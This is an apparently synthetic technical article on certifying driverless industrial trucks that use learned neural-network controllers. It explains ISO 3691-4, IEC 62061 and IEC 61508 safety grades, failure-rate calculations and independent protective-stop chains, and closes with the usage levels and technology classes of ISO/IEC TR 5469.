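# Safety certification of learned robot controllers under ISO 3691-4 and IEC 62061, and the case for runtime safety monitors

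## Functional safety and the place of a learned policy in a driverless truck

A driverless industrial truck is a forklift, pallet carrier or tow tractor that moves goods through a factory or warehouse without a driver. Most such trucks run software that engineers wrote rule by rule. Researchers have begun to replace some of that software with a learned policy, a controller that maps sensor data to motion commands. It is usually a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error. A loaded truck can crush a person, so its manufacturer has to show that the risk is acceptable before the truck operates near people. Much of that argument falls under functional safety, an engineering discipline developed for control systems whose behaviour engineers could specify, analyse and test in advance.

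### Safety functions and their grades

*Functional safety and IEC 61508*, an introductory guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health. Risk here combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to react to anything.

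IEC's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The engineers first look for everything that could hurt the person who cleans it, and find that the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen by 5 mm. Stopping the blade is a safety function, a function whose failure can immediately increase risk. The engineers then estimate how bad an injury would be and how often people lift the cover, and from this they derive how dependable the function has to be. The finished requirement specifies both the action, which is to switch off the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops in time, and the required degree of certainty, which is "SIL 2" in IEC's example.

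A safety function usually works by bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it presents no unacceptable risk. For a wheeled truck, this is usually standstill with the brakes applied. A stop that a safety function triggers to protect people is called a protective stop. Trucks are an easier case than aircraft, which have no comparable safe state in flight.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the machinery standard IEC 62061 uses the lower three. Another machinery standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety integrity in five performance levels (PLs), from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. Risk estimation determines which performance level a particular safety function needs (BSI, 2023).

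Both scales are based on the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of a safety function per hour. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary by a maker of safety controls, puts SIL 2 at one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, and SIL 3 at a tenth of that rate. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one truck, but a fleet of 100 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year, reaches it in two years. A dangerous failure means that the protective stop would not work if somebody stepped out, not that anyone has been injured. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* includes IEC's definition of a "safe failure", which covers a safety function that operates for no reason, as when a truck halts in front of an empty aisle. Such a stop loses some time but is otherwise harmless.

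### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures happen when components wear out, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a laser diode fades. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of identical parts is fairly stable, so engineers can estimate it. Systematic failures result from how people specified, designed or trained the system, and they recur whenever their triggering conditions do. For example, if a technician sets the detection area of a truck's scanner 20 cm too short and copies the setting to the whole fleet, every truck has the same gap, and replacing parts will not fix it.

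The distinction matters because the PFH limit in IEC 62061, as reproduced by Pilz, applies only to dangerous failures "because of dangerous random hardware failures". For systematic failures, the standards mostly prescribe how to write the specification, how to structure and review the software, and how independent the tester has to be. These requirements are important because random hardware failure is only one of the nine causes of dangerous failure listed in IEC's guide. The others include incorrect specifications, omitted safety requirements, software errors and human error. Writing about ordinary programmable controllers in 2004, IEC acknowledged in the same guide that with complex electronics it is impossible in practice to determine every failure mode or to test all possible behaviour.

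A neural network can overlook a person in dark overalls against a dark rack even when no component has failed. Given the same image, the network will normally make the same mistake again, so the failure is systematic, and component failure rates cannot be used to predict how often it will occur. Road vehicles have a separate standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, that the classical standards define functional safety with respect to faults, whereas ISO 21448 extends it to functions that are inadequate even without a fault.

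### The family of standards, and who certifies

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and is also intended as a basis for narrower standards. IEC 62061, the machinery standard, covers the design, integration and validation of safety-related control systems for machines (IEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2024), and IEC amended it again in March 2026. It excludes the design of complex programmable electronics, a category that includes even a microcontroller board, so whoever develops such a part has to use IEC 61508. A machine builder who buys a finished, certified safety controller can therefore stay within IEC 62061, but one who wants to use a neural network on a graphics processor in a safety function also needs IEC 61508.

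ISO 13849-1 has the same purpose as IEC 62061 but uses a different method, and IEC states that both are meant to achieve the same risk reduction. Performance level (PL) d, for example, covers the same range of probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) as safety integrity level (SIL) 2. ISO 3691-4 is the most specific of these standards. It covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems, and specifies which safety functions a truck needs and how reliable each must be. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 provide the methods for building those functions to the required level.

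The bodies that write these documents do not check trucks. IEC states that it provides no attestation of conformity and leaves this to independent certification bodies. In the European Union, the manufacturer is primarily responsible for assessing the machine, signing a declaration of conformity and affixing the CE mark. Under the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), this self-declaration is legally sufficient for an ordinary driverless truck. Many manufacturers still pay a test house, a private company such as TÜV SÜD or UL, to examine the product against a standard and issue a certificate, because customers and insurers ask for one. A notified body is an organisation, often the same test house, that a member state has designated to carry out the examinations required by law. The Directive's stricter procedures apply only to listed products, which include devices for detecting people and logic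 units for safety functions. Safety scanners and safety controllers are therefore listed, although the truck that carries them is not. Their makers may still assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

Technical standards acquire legal weight through harmonisation. The European edition of IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) provides "one voluntary means" of conforming to the Directive. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites the standard, a manufacturer who complies with it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may instead argue for conformity from scratch, but this requires extensive argument for a learned component in a safety function.

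### How a forklift policy learns, and what it puts out

*Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data* (Oishi, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a forklift driven by a neural network, built at Toyota Central R&D Labs. The forklift's task is to drive up to a pallet and pick it up. Two cameras point along the sides of the truck, roughly where a human driver would lean out to check the forks. A standard image-recognition network condenses each picture into 512 numbers. The policy combines these with the truck's velocity, its rate of turn and its previous commands, for a total of 1,029 inputs, and outputs throttle and steering commands, each between −1 and 1. The control loop runs fifteen times a second.

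The researchers used reinforcement learning instead of writing steering rules. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The reward rose as the forks came closer to the pallet, stayed near a smooth reference curve and pointed along it. Pushing the pallet, driving too fast, changing commands abruptly and lingering near the start all reduced it. The researchers trained the network entirely in a photorealistic simulator and randomly varied the floor colours, lighting and speed readings so that the network would not depend on one particular look. They then moved the policy unchanged to a 1/14-scale model forklift, 31 cm long.

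The policy succeeded in six of ten attempts. Three people who drove the model truck by joystick from the same camera images, after three minutes of practice, succeeded in five, four and nine, which also averages 60%. Their successful approaches took 16.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for the policy. A separate network that decided whether to lift the forks was right nine times out of ten; its one error was to lift with the forks inserted on one side only. These results are respectable for a first step, but the reward is more relevant to safety because it has no term for people. The truck drove in a walled square 1.8 m across, and nothing else in its training trained the policy to stop for anyone.

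Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data*, report a very different success rate from two years earlier. They adapted a vision-language-action model, a large network that generates movements from camera images and a written instruction, which had been trained mainly on robot arms. The network learned to imitate 9.38 hours of simulated driving, generated by a conventional program with access to exact positions, and then 0.8 hours of real driving by people with a joystick. It outputs throttle, steering angle and fork height. Told to fetch a pallet from a lorry and put it down in the zone of a given colour, the model truck succeeded in all 18 trials. A version adapted with only the simulated data failed all 18, and one adapted with only the real data succeeded in half.

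Eighteen successes in a row are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 15%. The trials were again at 1/14 scale, in the two environments where the real training data was collected, and Oishi and Ito say that a full-size truck will need further validation. The network needs about 100 milliseconds for one computation on a separate computer with two graphics processors, so the system starts a new one every 200 milliseconds. It carries out the commands predicted for the period from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the picture was taken, which means the truck always acts on a picture at least 200 milliseconds old. At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, a full-size truck would travel 30 to 60 cm before it began to respond to anything new.

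Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined the two training methods in *Heterogeneous Multi-Expert Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Goal Tasks in Autonomous Forklifts*. Their networks first imitate a rule-based driver and then improve by reinforcement learning. Separate networks handle driving, picking up and setting down, and a hand-written planner switches between them. The system was tested only in simulation, where it completed 94.2% of its tasks, compared with 62.5% for the baselines. Unlike the Toyota policies, it has to steer around moving obstacles, using a laser scanner, and its training penalises collisions.

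### Where the policy sits

In a full-size truck driving at 1.5 m/s, for example, the learned policy runs on an ordinary industrial computer, reads cameras and sends throttle and steering commands to the drive. A second, three-part chain begins with a safety laser scanner at the front, which sweeps a beam across a plane near the floor to check whether anything is inside a preset area called the protective field. The scanner sends the result to a safety controller, a small computer with duplicate channels that check each other. If the field is not clear, the controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, stopping the truck even if the policy is commanding full throttle.

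The standards grade safety functions, so a learned policy has to meet a grade only if it is part of one. Under IEC's guide, any system that carries out safety functions is safety-related, whatever its technology, and this includes an equipment control system if it carries them out itself. The safety-related system includes every part the function needs, from the sensor through the logic to the final actuator. On the example truck, those parts are the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The policy's computer is not one of them, so no SIL or PL applies to it, however large and opaque the network is. If the scanner were removed and the truck relied on the policy to brake for people, the same network on the same computer would have to meet the grade for that function.

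One of the two instructions that Oishi and Ito's model responds to is "Stop and wait". The response is learned, so it is not equivalent to a stop button, although a site manager might treat it as one. Chen and colleagues write that their 1.5 cm placement precision amounts to "meeting strict industrial safety standards", but placement precision measures performance. Functional safety standards grade the dependability of the functions that protect people, which a success rate in simulation does not establish.

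Hess and colleagues offer a formula that shows what the separate chain achieves. They express risk as a product of four factors and compare it with whatever limit the responsible standard or regulation sets:

R(hazardous behaviour) × P(critical event | hazardous behaviour) × P(no control | critical event) × P(severe harm | no control)

In an example with invented figures, once every 100 hours the policy drives on when it should have stopped. A person is close enough to be in danger one time in ten, and an uncontrolled collision causes severe injury one time in ten. If nothing else on the truck can stop it, the third factor is 1, and the product is one severe injury in 10,000 hours, or about two years of double shifts. A safety chain that stops the truck in all but one of 10,000 such events reduces the rate to one in 100 million hours without any change to the policy.

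This makes it attractive to leave the network alone and certify something simpler beside it. But the third factor is a probability conditional on the policy having already created the dangerous situation, so the PFH of the scanner chain does not determine it. A counterbalance forklift steers with its rear wheels, so its tail swings outwards in a turn. If the policy tends to turn sharply beside people, the third factor can be close to 1 even when a scanner that covers only the front works perfectly.

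The safety functions must also be independent of the policy. Under IEC 61508, if one system implements several safety functions without sufficient independence between them, the strictest SIL among them applies to the whole system. The same concern arises if the safety logic runs as a program on the policy's computer, where a crash or an overload caused by the network could disable the protective stop. Field selection can create a less visible dependence. Trucks commonly switch to a smaller protective field when they slow down, and if the policy's computer selects the field, the scanner chain depends on the policy for its most important setting. That computer is then part of the safety function under IEC's sensor-to-actuator definition.

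A protective stop covers only the hazards it was designed for. Oishi and Ito's policy sets fork height as well as speed, and a scanner that scans a plane near the floor does not protect against a pallet sliding off the forks at two metres. The engineers have to ask separately for each of the truck's hazards whether the policy is part of a safety function, because the answer for collisions does not carry over to falling loads.

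## What ISO 3691-4 and IEC 62061 require of a driverless truck

A manufacturer can use ISO 3691-4 and IEC 62061 together to determine where a learned policy would need its own safety grade and what evidence that grade would require.

### The editions and their legal standing

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the second edition of ISO 3691-4, replaced the 2020 edition in June 2023. It applies to powered trucks designed to operate automatically, such as automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, but not to remotely controlled trucks. It covers every method of navigation except purely mechanical guidance such as rails, so a truck steered by a neural network comes under the standard just like one that follows a wire in the floor. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of certain settings, including public zones, freezers and explosive atmospheres, which a manufacturer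 has to assess separately.

The relevant edition of IEC 62061 dates from 2021, and IEC amended it in 2024 and again in March 2026. According to DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 are both harmonised. The European text of ISO 3691-4 appears in *Industrial trucks* (2024), published by Slovakia's standards office, ÚNMS SR. It leaves ISO's wording unchanged and adds an annex that matches the clauses to the requirements of the Machinery Directive. The presumption of conformity lasts only while the Official Journal cites the standard.

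That annex refers only to the Directive. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Directive in January 2027, so a manufacturer who plans to sell a truck after that date has to check whether the Journal has cited the standard under the Regulation as well.

### The functions and their grades

ISO 3691-4 is a type-C standard, which covers one kind of machine, while ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 are type-B standards, which cover one aspect of safety across many machines. Where the two types differ, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines built to it, as ISO states in the introduction. ISO 13849-1 does not set a performance level for any particular application, as its scope states (ISO, 2023). According to DGUV, engineers can use the risk estimation method in ISO 13849-1 unless a product standard has fixed the level. ISO 3691-4 fixes most of these levels for driverless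 trucks.

Clause 4.11 of ISO 3691-4 covers the safety-related parts of the control system. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German test house TÜV Rheinland, describes the first edition's table of 27 safety functions, each with its main risk and a minimum performance level under ISO 13849-1. ISO revised clause 4 for the second edition, so a manufacturer has to check the levels below against the newer table.

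Control of the braking system (clause 4.2) needs at least PL d, because its failure can lead to a collision with a person. Control of the parking brake needs only PL b, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures per hour. TÜV Rheinland lists the parking brake's risks as unintended movement and loss of braking performance, and expects periodic maintenance to check the brake for wear. The European annex links clause 4.2 to the Directive's requirements on power failure and uncontrolled movement. Truck builders usually meet these requirements with spring-applied brakes that need electric current to release, so the truck stops if its battery dies.

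Detection of persons in the path (4.8.2) also needs PL d. EN 1525, the 1997 European standard that ISO 3691-4 replaced, required only a device that generated a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck, and set no grade for it. Under ISO 3691-4, the truck itself must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland concludes that the manufacturer must therefore assess the whole system, including the brakes. For example, if a truck needs two metres to stop, even a certified scanner won't prevent a collision if its range is only one metre.

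The word "stationary" limits this requirement considerably. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path among the cases the standard does not cover. For example, a truck that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.2 m and 1.3 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes for positioning protective devices, covers about two metres. Someone well clear of the protective field when the truck begins to brake can therefore still walk into it before the truck stops.

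Clause 5.2 of ISO 3691-4 contains the tests for detecting people. The tester places two cylinders in the truck's path, one at a time, and the truck must stop for both. One lies across the path and is 200 mm thick and 600 mm long. The other stands upright and is 70 mm thick and 400 mm high, roughly the size of a lower leg. The test suits a laser scanner, which responds to any object that reflects enough light. It is much less informative for a camera network trained to recognise people, which might ignore a plain cylinder and still stop for every person, or stop for the cylinder and miss someone crouching beside a pallet.

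Clause 4.3 covers speed control, with separate requirements for overspeed detection and the relation between speed and stability. Steering (4.6) is the exception, as TÜV Rheinland points out, because the table gives no performance level for it. TÜV Rheinland counts this among the standard's limitations, since the tolerable speed and the performance level for detecting people both depend on the direction of travel. However, in the European annex, ÚNMS SR lists clause 4.6 with braking and speed control under the Directive's requirement for safe and reliable control systems. A manufacturer must still show that a steering fault cannot create a hazardous situation, but has no fixed performance level to meet.

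It is less clear whether a manufacturer may use IEC 62061 for these functions. ISO 3691-4 lists both parts of ISO 13849 among its normative references, the documents whose content forms part of the requirements, but omits IEC 62061. A truck builder therefore does not have to apply IEC 62061, but the omission does not prove that clause 4.11 rules it out as an alternative. The cautious course is to express the result for the whole function as a performance level and to use IEC 62061 or IEC 61508 for subsystems, such as a safety controller that comes with a SIL certificate. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 now both contain guidance on how they relate to each other, and IEC TS 63394, a technical specification published in 2023, gives further guidance on applying either. A manufacturer who applies IEC 62061 to the complete function would have to argue that SIL 2 satisfies a requirement for PL d. This is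 straightforward for failure rates, because the two grades cover the same range.

### Operating zones

A truck that is acceptable in a wide aisle can crush someone in a narrow one, so ISO 3691-4 also covers the areas where trucks run, and its Annex A specifies how to prepare them. The site operator does most of this work, so the trade notice *Updated Edition of ISO 3691-4 Published* (Motion and Mechatronics, 2023) describes the standard as applying to operators as well as manufacturers.

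ISO 3691-4 defines the operating zone as the area in which a truck runs. An operating hazard zone is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, for example because clearances are low or the truck is transferring a load. A restricted zone is an enclosed space meant to keep out unauthorised people. A confined zone, which EN 1525 did not have, is an enclosed space meant to keep out everybody.

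A zone's classification depends on clearances and on whether the truck's person detection is active. TÜV Rheinland's extract from the first edition covers a truck with more than 500 mm of free space on both sides and in the direction of travel. With active detection at PL d, the truck may drive at its rated speed, and the area counts as an ordinary operating zone. If the truck deliberately suspends ("mutes") detection, for instance to drive right up to a rack, the limit falls to 0.3 m/s and the area becomes an operating hazard zone, which needs floor markings or extra warnings.

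These clearances are distances between the truck and fixed structures such as walls and racks, so the planner has to know where the truck will drive. If the truck follows a wire in the floor, the planner can measure them from the wire's route. A truck steered by a learned policy may take a different path each time. If it drifts 300 mm towards a rack, a clearance of 500 mm shrinks to 200 mm, and the aisle no longer meets the conditions under which the planner classified it. The manufacturer can plan for the widest corridor the policy might use, or add a function that stops the truck when it leaves a permitted corridor. If people's safety depends on that function, it is a safety function and needs a grade.

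### From a risk estimate to a SIL

When no product standard has fixed the grade, engineers who use IEC 62061 derive it from the risk. An informative annex to the standard offers a scoring scheme for this. The engineers score the hazard as though the safety function did not exist. Severity ranges from 1, an injury that needs first aid, to 4, which covers death and the loss of an eye or an arm. Three other scores describe how likely the harm is:

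- Exposure reaches its maximum of 5 when people are near the machine at least once a day.
- The probability of the hazardous event runs from 1 for negligible to 5 for very high.
- Avoidance gets 1 if a person can probably escape, 3 if escape is sometimes possible and 5 if it is impossible.

The sum of these three scores is the class, and a matrix combines class and severity into a SIL. Suppose a truck could crush someone in a busy aisle. Severity is 4 and exposure is 5. People can often step aside from a slow truck, so avoidance gets a 3. If engineers rate the hazardous event as unlikely and give it a 2, the class is 10 and the matrix requires SIL 2. If they give it a 3, the class rises to 11 and the requirement to SIL 3.

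A learned policy makes this probability score hard to keep low, even if the policy is entirely outside the safety function. The score depends partly on how predictably the machine behaves, and the annex expects positive reasons for choosing a low value. An engineer who has written the driving rules can give such reasons, but a manufacturer with a neural network and a few weeks of trials may have none and would then have to enter a 5. That would raise the class in the example to 13, resulting in SIL 3.

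ISO 3691-4 requires PL d, the equivalent of SIL 2, and takes precedence as the type-C standard. A manufacturer who meets the levels in its table therefore meets the requirement as written. But these levels are minimums, and they are the same for every truck, however often its controller drives towards people. In the risk formula from Hess and colleagues, a policy that creates dangerous situations more often increases the first factor, while the grade of the protective stop stays the same. An assessor can reasonably ask for evidence that the policy is no more erratic than a conventional controller before accepting PL d as sufficient.

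### Redundancy, diagnostics and common causes

Once the SIL is set, the engineers divide the safety function into subsystems, typically one that detects the danger, one that evaluates the signal and one that reacts. Each subsystem must meet several kinds of requirements. Siemens' reference manual *Safety Integrated* (2020) lists three aims of functional safety: avoiding systematic faults, controlling those that remain and controlling random faults.

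The basic architectures in IEC 62061 differ in whether a subsystem has one channel or two and whether it tests itself. In a single channel without tests, any dangerous failure disables the function, so the subsystem's PFH is the component's dangerous failure rate. A second channel keeps the function working after one fault, and self-tests can find that fault before the second channel fails too. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that the tests detect. For example, a safety controller can compare the two contacts of an emergency-stop button and stop the machine if they disagree.

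Two channels help only if they do not fail together. Water in a shared connector or a voltage surge can disable both at once, and IEC 62061 accounts for this with a common-cause factor, β, the proportion of dangerous failures that strike both channels. For two identical channels with self-tests, the calculation is approximately:

PFH = (1 − β)² × λ² × [DC × T₂ + (1 − DC) × T₁] + β × λ

Here λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel, DC is the diagnostic coverage, T₂ is the time between self-tests, and T₁ is the time until someone tests or replaces the whole subsystem. The first part of the formula is the chance that both channels fail separately before anyone notices, and the second is the chance that one cause disables both.

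Suppose a truck has a pair of contactors, the heavy relays that cut the power to a motor, each with a dangerous failure rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Self-tests run every hour and detect 99% of the failures, the contactors stay in service for 20 years, and β is 10%. The first part then comes to about 8 × 10⁻¹² per hour and the second to 7.3 × 10⁻⁹, nearly a thousand times as much, so almost all of the remaining danger comes from common causes. Better self-tests or a third contactor of the same type would achieve very little, but separating the wiring might help.

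IEC 62061 also limits a subsystem's SIL according to its structure, so a manufacturer cannot compensate for a weak design with an optimistic PFH calculation. If between 60% and 90% of a subsystem's failures are either safe or detected, the limit is SIL 1 for a single channel and SIL 2 for two channels.

### When software falls under IEC 61508-3

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate λ, and IEC 62061 covers it through rules for specification, review and testing. The developer has to repeat the relevant steps after every change, and the requirements are stricter for programming languages that allow more freedom.

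The simplest case is a program for a certified safety controller, written in a language that limits the programmer to connecting ready-made blocks. A typical program on a truck would remove the drive power if the field is not clear. An assessor can trace each of its few inputs to the output, and IEC 62061 contains all the requirements the developer needs. A general-purpose language such as C++ allows many more kinds of error and is subject to stricter requirements.

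IEC 62061 does not cover complex programmable electronics, so their developers have to follow IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. IEC 61508-3 applies to the operating software of a safety controller, and it would apply to a neural network that decided whether to brake for a person.

Under IEC 61508-3, developers should derive the software design from written safety requirements and verify each step against the one before. Training a controller does not produce those intermediate steps. The developer has a data set, a training program and several million parameters, and none of the parameters corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a person in dark clothing".

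### The sum for a complete safety function

The PFH of the whole function is the sum of its subsystems' values, plus an allowance for dangerous errors in digital communication between them. The engineers then compare the total with the limits:

| PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | SIL in IEC 62061 | PL in ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
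| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |

Siemens published a worked example of an emergency stop for a machine in 2023. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reproduce its figures under both standards:

| Subsystem | PFH under IEC 62061 | PFH under ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency-stop button | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
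| Evaluation: safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The value for evaluation is the sum of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor with its safe communication, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The total under IEC 62061 is near the lower end of the SIL 3 band and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 80 million hours. The fleet of 100 trucks in the earlier example would need about 160 years to accumulate that many hours.

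The contactors account for nearly 60% of this total and the button for only 1%. Under ISO 13849-1, the same two contactors have one-fifth the PFH because the standard makes a different assumption about common-cause failures. The IEC 62061 calculation uses a β of 10%, which Ding and colleagues call conservative, whereas the tabulated values in ISO 13849-1 assume about 2% for a design that passes its common-cause checklist. Multiplying a rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ by each percentage gives almost exactly the two published figures. A PFH is therefore an estimate that depends on its assumptions, and its second decimal place should not be treated as a measurement. The comparison with the band is more robust, since both totals are far below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

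On a truck, a laser scanner replaces the button in the example, and the brake control adds its own failure rate, which is left out here for simplicity. If the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ and is certified to SIL 2, the total for the scanner, controller and contactors is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸. This is just inside the SIL 3 band, but the function is limited to SIL 2 because a safety function cannot have a higher SIL than its weakest subsystem. SIL 2 is still sufficient for the PL d that ISO 3691-4 requires, and the failure rate is about a tenth of the maximum allowed for that level.

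The learned policy is not part of this sum as long as the scanner, the controller and the contactors stop the truck without relying on it. Retraining the network, even every week, would not change the total.

If the same truck relied on the policy's computer to detect people, the PFH sum would have to include that computer. Suppose it is an ordinary industrial machine that fails once in 100,000 hours, and half of its failures are dangerous. As a single channel without self-tests, it would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times the limit for SIL 2. A second computer with good mutual checks could lower the hardware value. But if both ran the same network on the same camera images, they would overlook the same person. The β for that kind of error is close to 100%, and the PFH calculation leaves it out because it covers only random hardware failures.

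### How driving functions draw the policy in

A policy can unintentionally become part of a safety function, because the protective stop relies on assumptions about how the truck drives. The first assumption is about speed. The truck in the earlier illustration stops within 1.2 m from 1.5 m/s, but from 2 m/s it needs 1.9 m, and a protective field 1.4 m long would be half a metre too short. If only the policy keeps the truck at 1.5 m/s, the protective stop depends on the policy. Overspeed detection under clause 4.3.1 removes this dependence, provided that it measures speed with its own sensors and can stop the truck by itself. Whatever speed the policy then commands, the worst outcome is an unnecessary stop.

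Steering is harder to separate. ISO defines the path as the area that the truck and its load sweep, and person detection has to cover that area. If the policy suddenly commands a turn with a radius of 1.5 m, a truck that needs 1.2 m to stop will move about 45 cm sideways before it stops. A protective field only slightly wider than the truck would miss anyone standing there. The manufacturer can widen the field to cover every possible turn, but then the truck will stop constantly in narrow aisles. Alternatively, the manufacturer can measure the steering angle with safety-rated sensors and switch fields accordingly, which makes the angle measurement part of the safety function but keeps the policy out of it. The truck may also need a limit on how quickly the steering can turn, because switching the field after the wheels have moved is too late.

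A learned policy can also become part of the safety function through a virtual bumper, which ISO defines as a contactless sensor that triggers a reaction when something enters its detection zone. ISO notes that the reaction can be a change of path or speed instead of a stop. A designer might therefore let the policy steer around a person to keep the goods moving. This is acceptable as long as an independent stop remains in place in case the manoeuvre goes wrong. If the swerve replaces the stop, the policy replaces the contactors as the reaction subsystem and must meet the full grade required of the safety function.

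Load handling affects stability because lifting a load raises the truck's centre of gravity. In a simple model that ignores suspension and tyres, a truck tips sideways in a curve when v²/r exceeds g × b/h, where v is the speed, r the radius of the curve, b the horizontal distance from the centre of gravity to the tipping edge and h the height of the centre of gravity above the floor. With b = 0.4 m, r = 1.5 m and h = 1.2 m, the truck can take the curve at up to 2.2 m/s. If the policy raises the forks until h is 2 m, the limit falls to 1.7 m/s.

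ISO 3691-4 requires stability tests, such as placing the truck on a tilting platform (4.7). These tests measure what the truck can withstand, but they don't show whether a policy will keep it within those limits. The standard covers the link between speed and stability under speed control (4.3.2). For a policy like Oishi and Ito's, which commands throttle, steering and fork height together, the manufacturer needs a separate function that measures fork height and limits speed and steering accordingly. Without this function, the truck stays upright only as long as the policy chooses a safe combination of the three commands.

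## What AI standards and EU law say about learned components

ISO 3691-4 and IEC 62061 contain no requirements specific to neural networks, so a manufacturer who wants to use one for a safety function has to start with IEC 61508. The software part of that standard has a single entry on artificial intelligence. A technical report, a planned series of specifications and two EU regulations are now also relevant.

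### The entry in IEC 61508-3

The tables in Annex A of IEC 61508-3 grade development techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". In the 2010 edition, item 5 in the software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Detecting people in a truck's path needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, so neural networks appear to be not recommended for this function.

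The entry covers only software that recognises a fault in a running system and works out how to correct it, so it does not literally cover a network that detects people in camera images. The entry also lists the technique as "not recommended" rather than prohibited, so a developer may still use it after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor.

In practice, people read the standard more broadly. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an interpretation that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI methods even for diagnostics. Two of the four authors work for the test house TÜV Nord and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, so they probably know how assessors apply the standard. This interpretation overstates the entry, but deleting the entry would not help a manufacturer much,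 because the standard's other software requirements would remain.

IEC is reviewing the entry for future editions. It is also reviewing the next entry in the table, on dynamic reconfiguration, which is relevant to a robot whose network keeps changing as it learns. Klüver and colleagues expect the next edition to change the position on AI, or at least to give some hints on how to qualify AI. The 2010 wording applies until a new edition replaces it.

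### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled machine, and AI tools for developing safety functions. A technical report provides information and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with TR 5469.

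Its central idea is a classification with two axes. The usage level describes what the AI does. The truck examples in this table are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that decides when to brake for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that checks the scanner signal for signs of a dirty lens |
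| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A policy that affects how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and without any effect on it | A network that counts pallets on a separate computer |

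Level A2 is not automatically less demanding than A1, because the evaluation depends on how much the safety function relies on the network's diagnosis. If the truck relies on the network to detect a dirty lens, for example, a missed diagnosis can keep the protective stop from triggering when it is needed.

The technology class describes how well engineers can demonstrate that the AI is safe. A component is in class I if they can develop and review it entirely with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. In class III, they cannot identify such requirements and methods. One system can contain components from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that perform a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely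 to be class II or III.

The two axes together determine what evidence a developer needs:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing functional safety standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements for that usage level | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards |

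Two footnotes to the original table specify when the AI may learn. At levels A1 to C, it may learn only during development. At level D, it may continue to learn during operation, since nothing it learns can affect the safety function.

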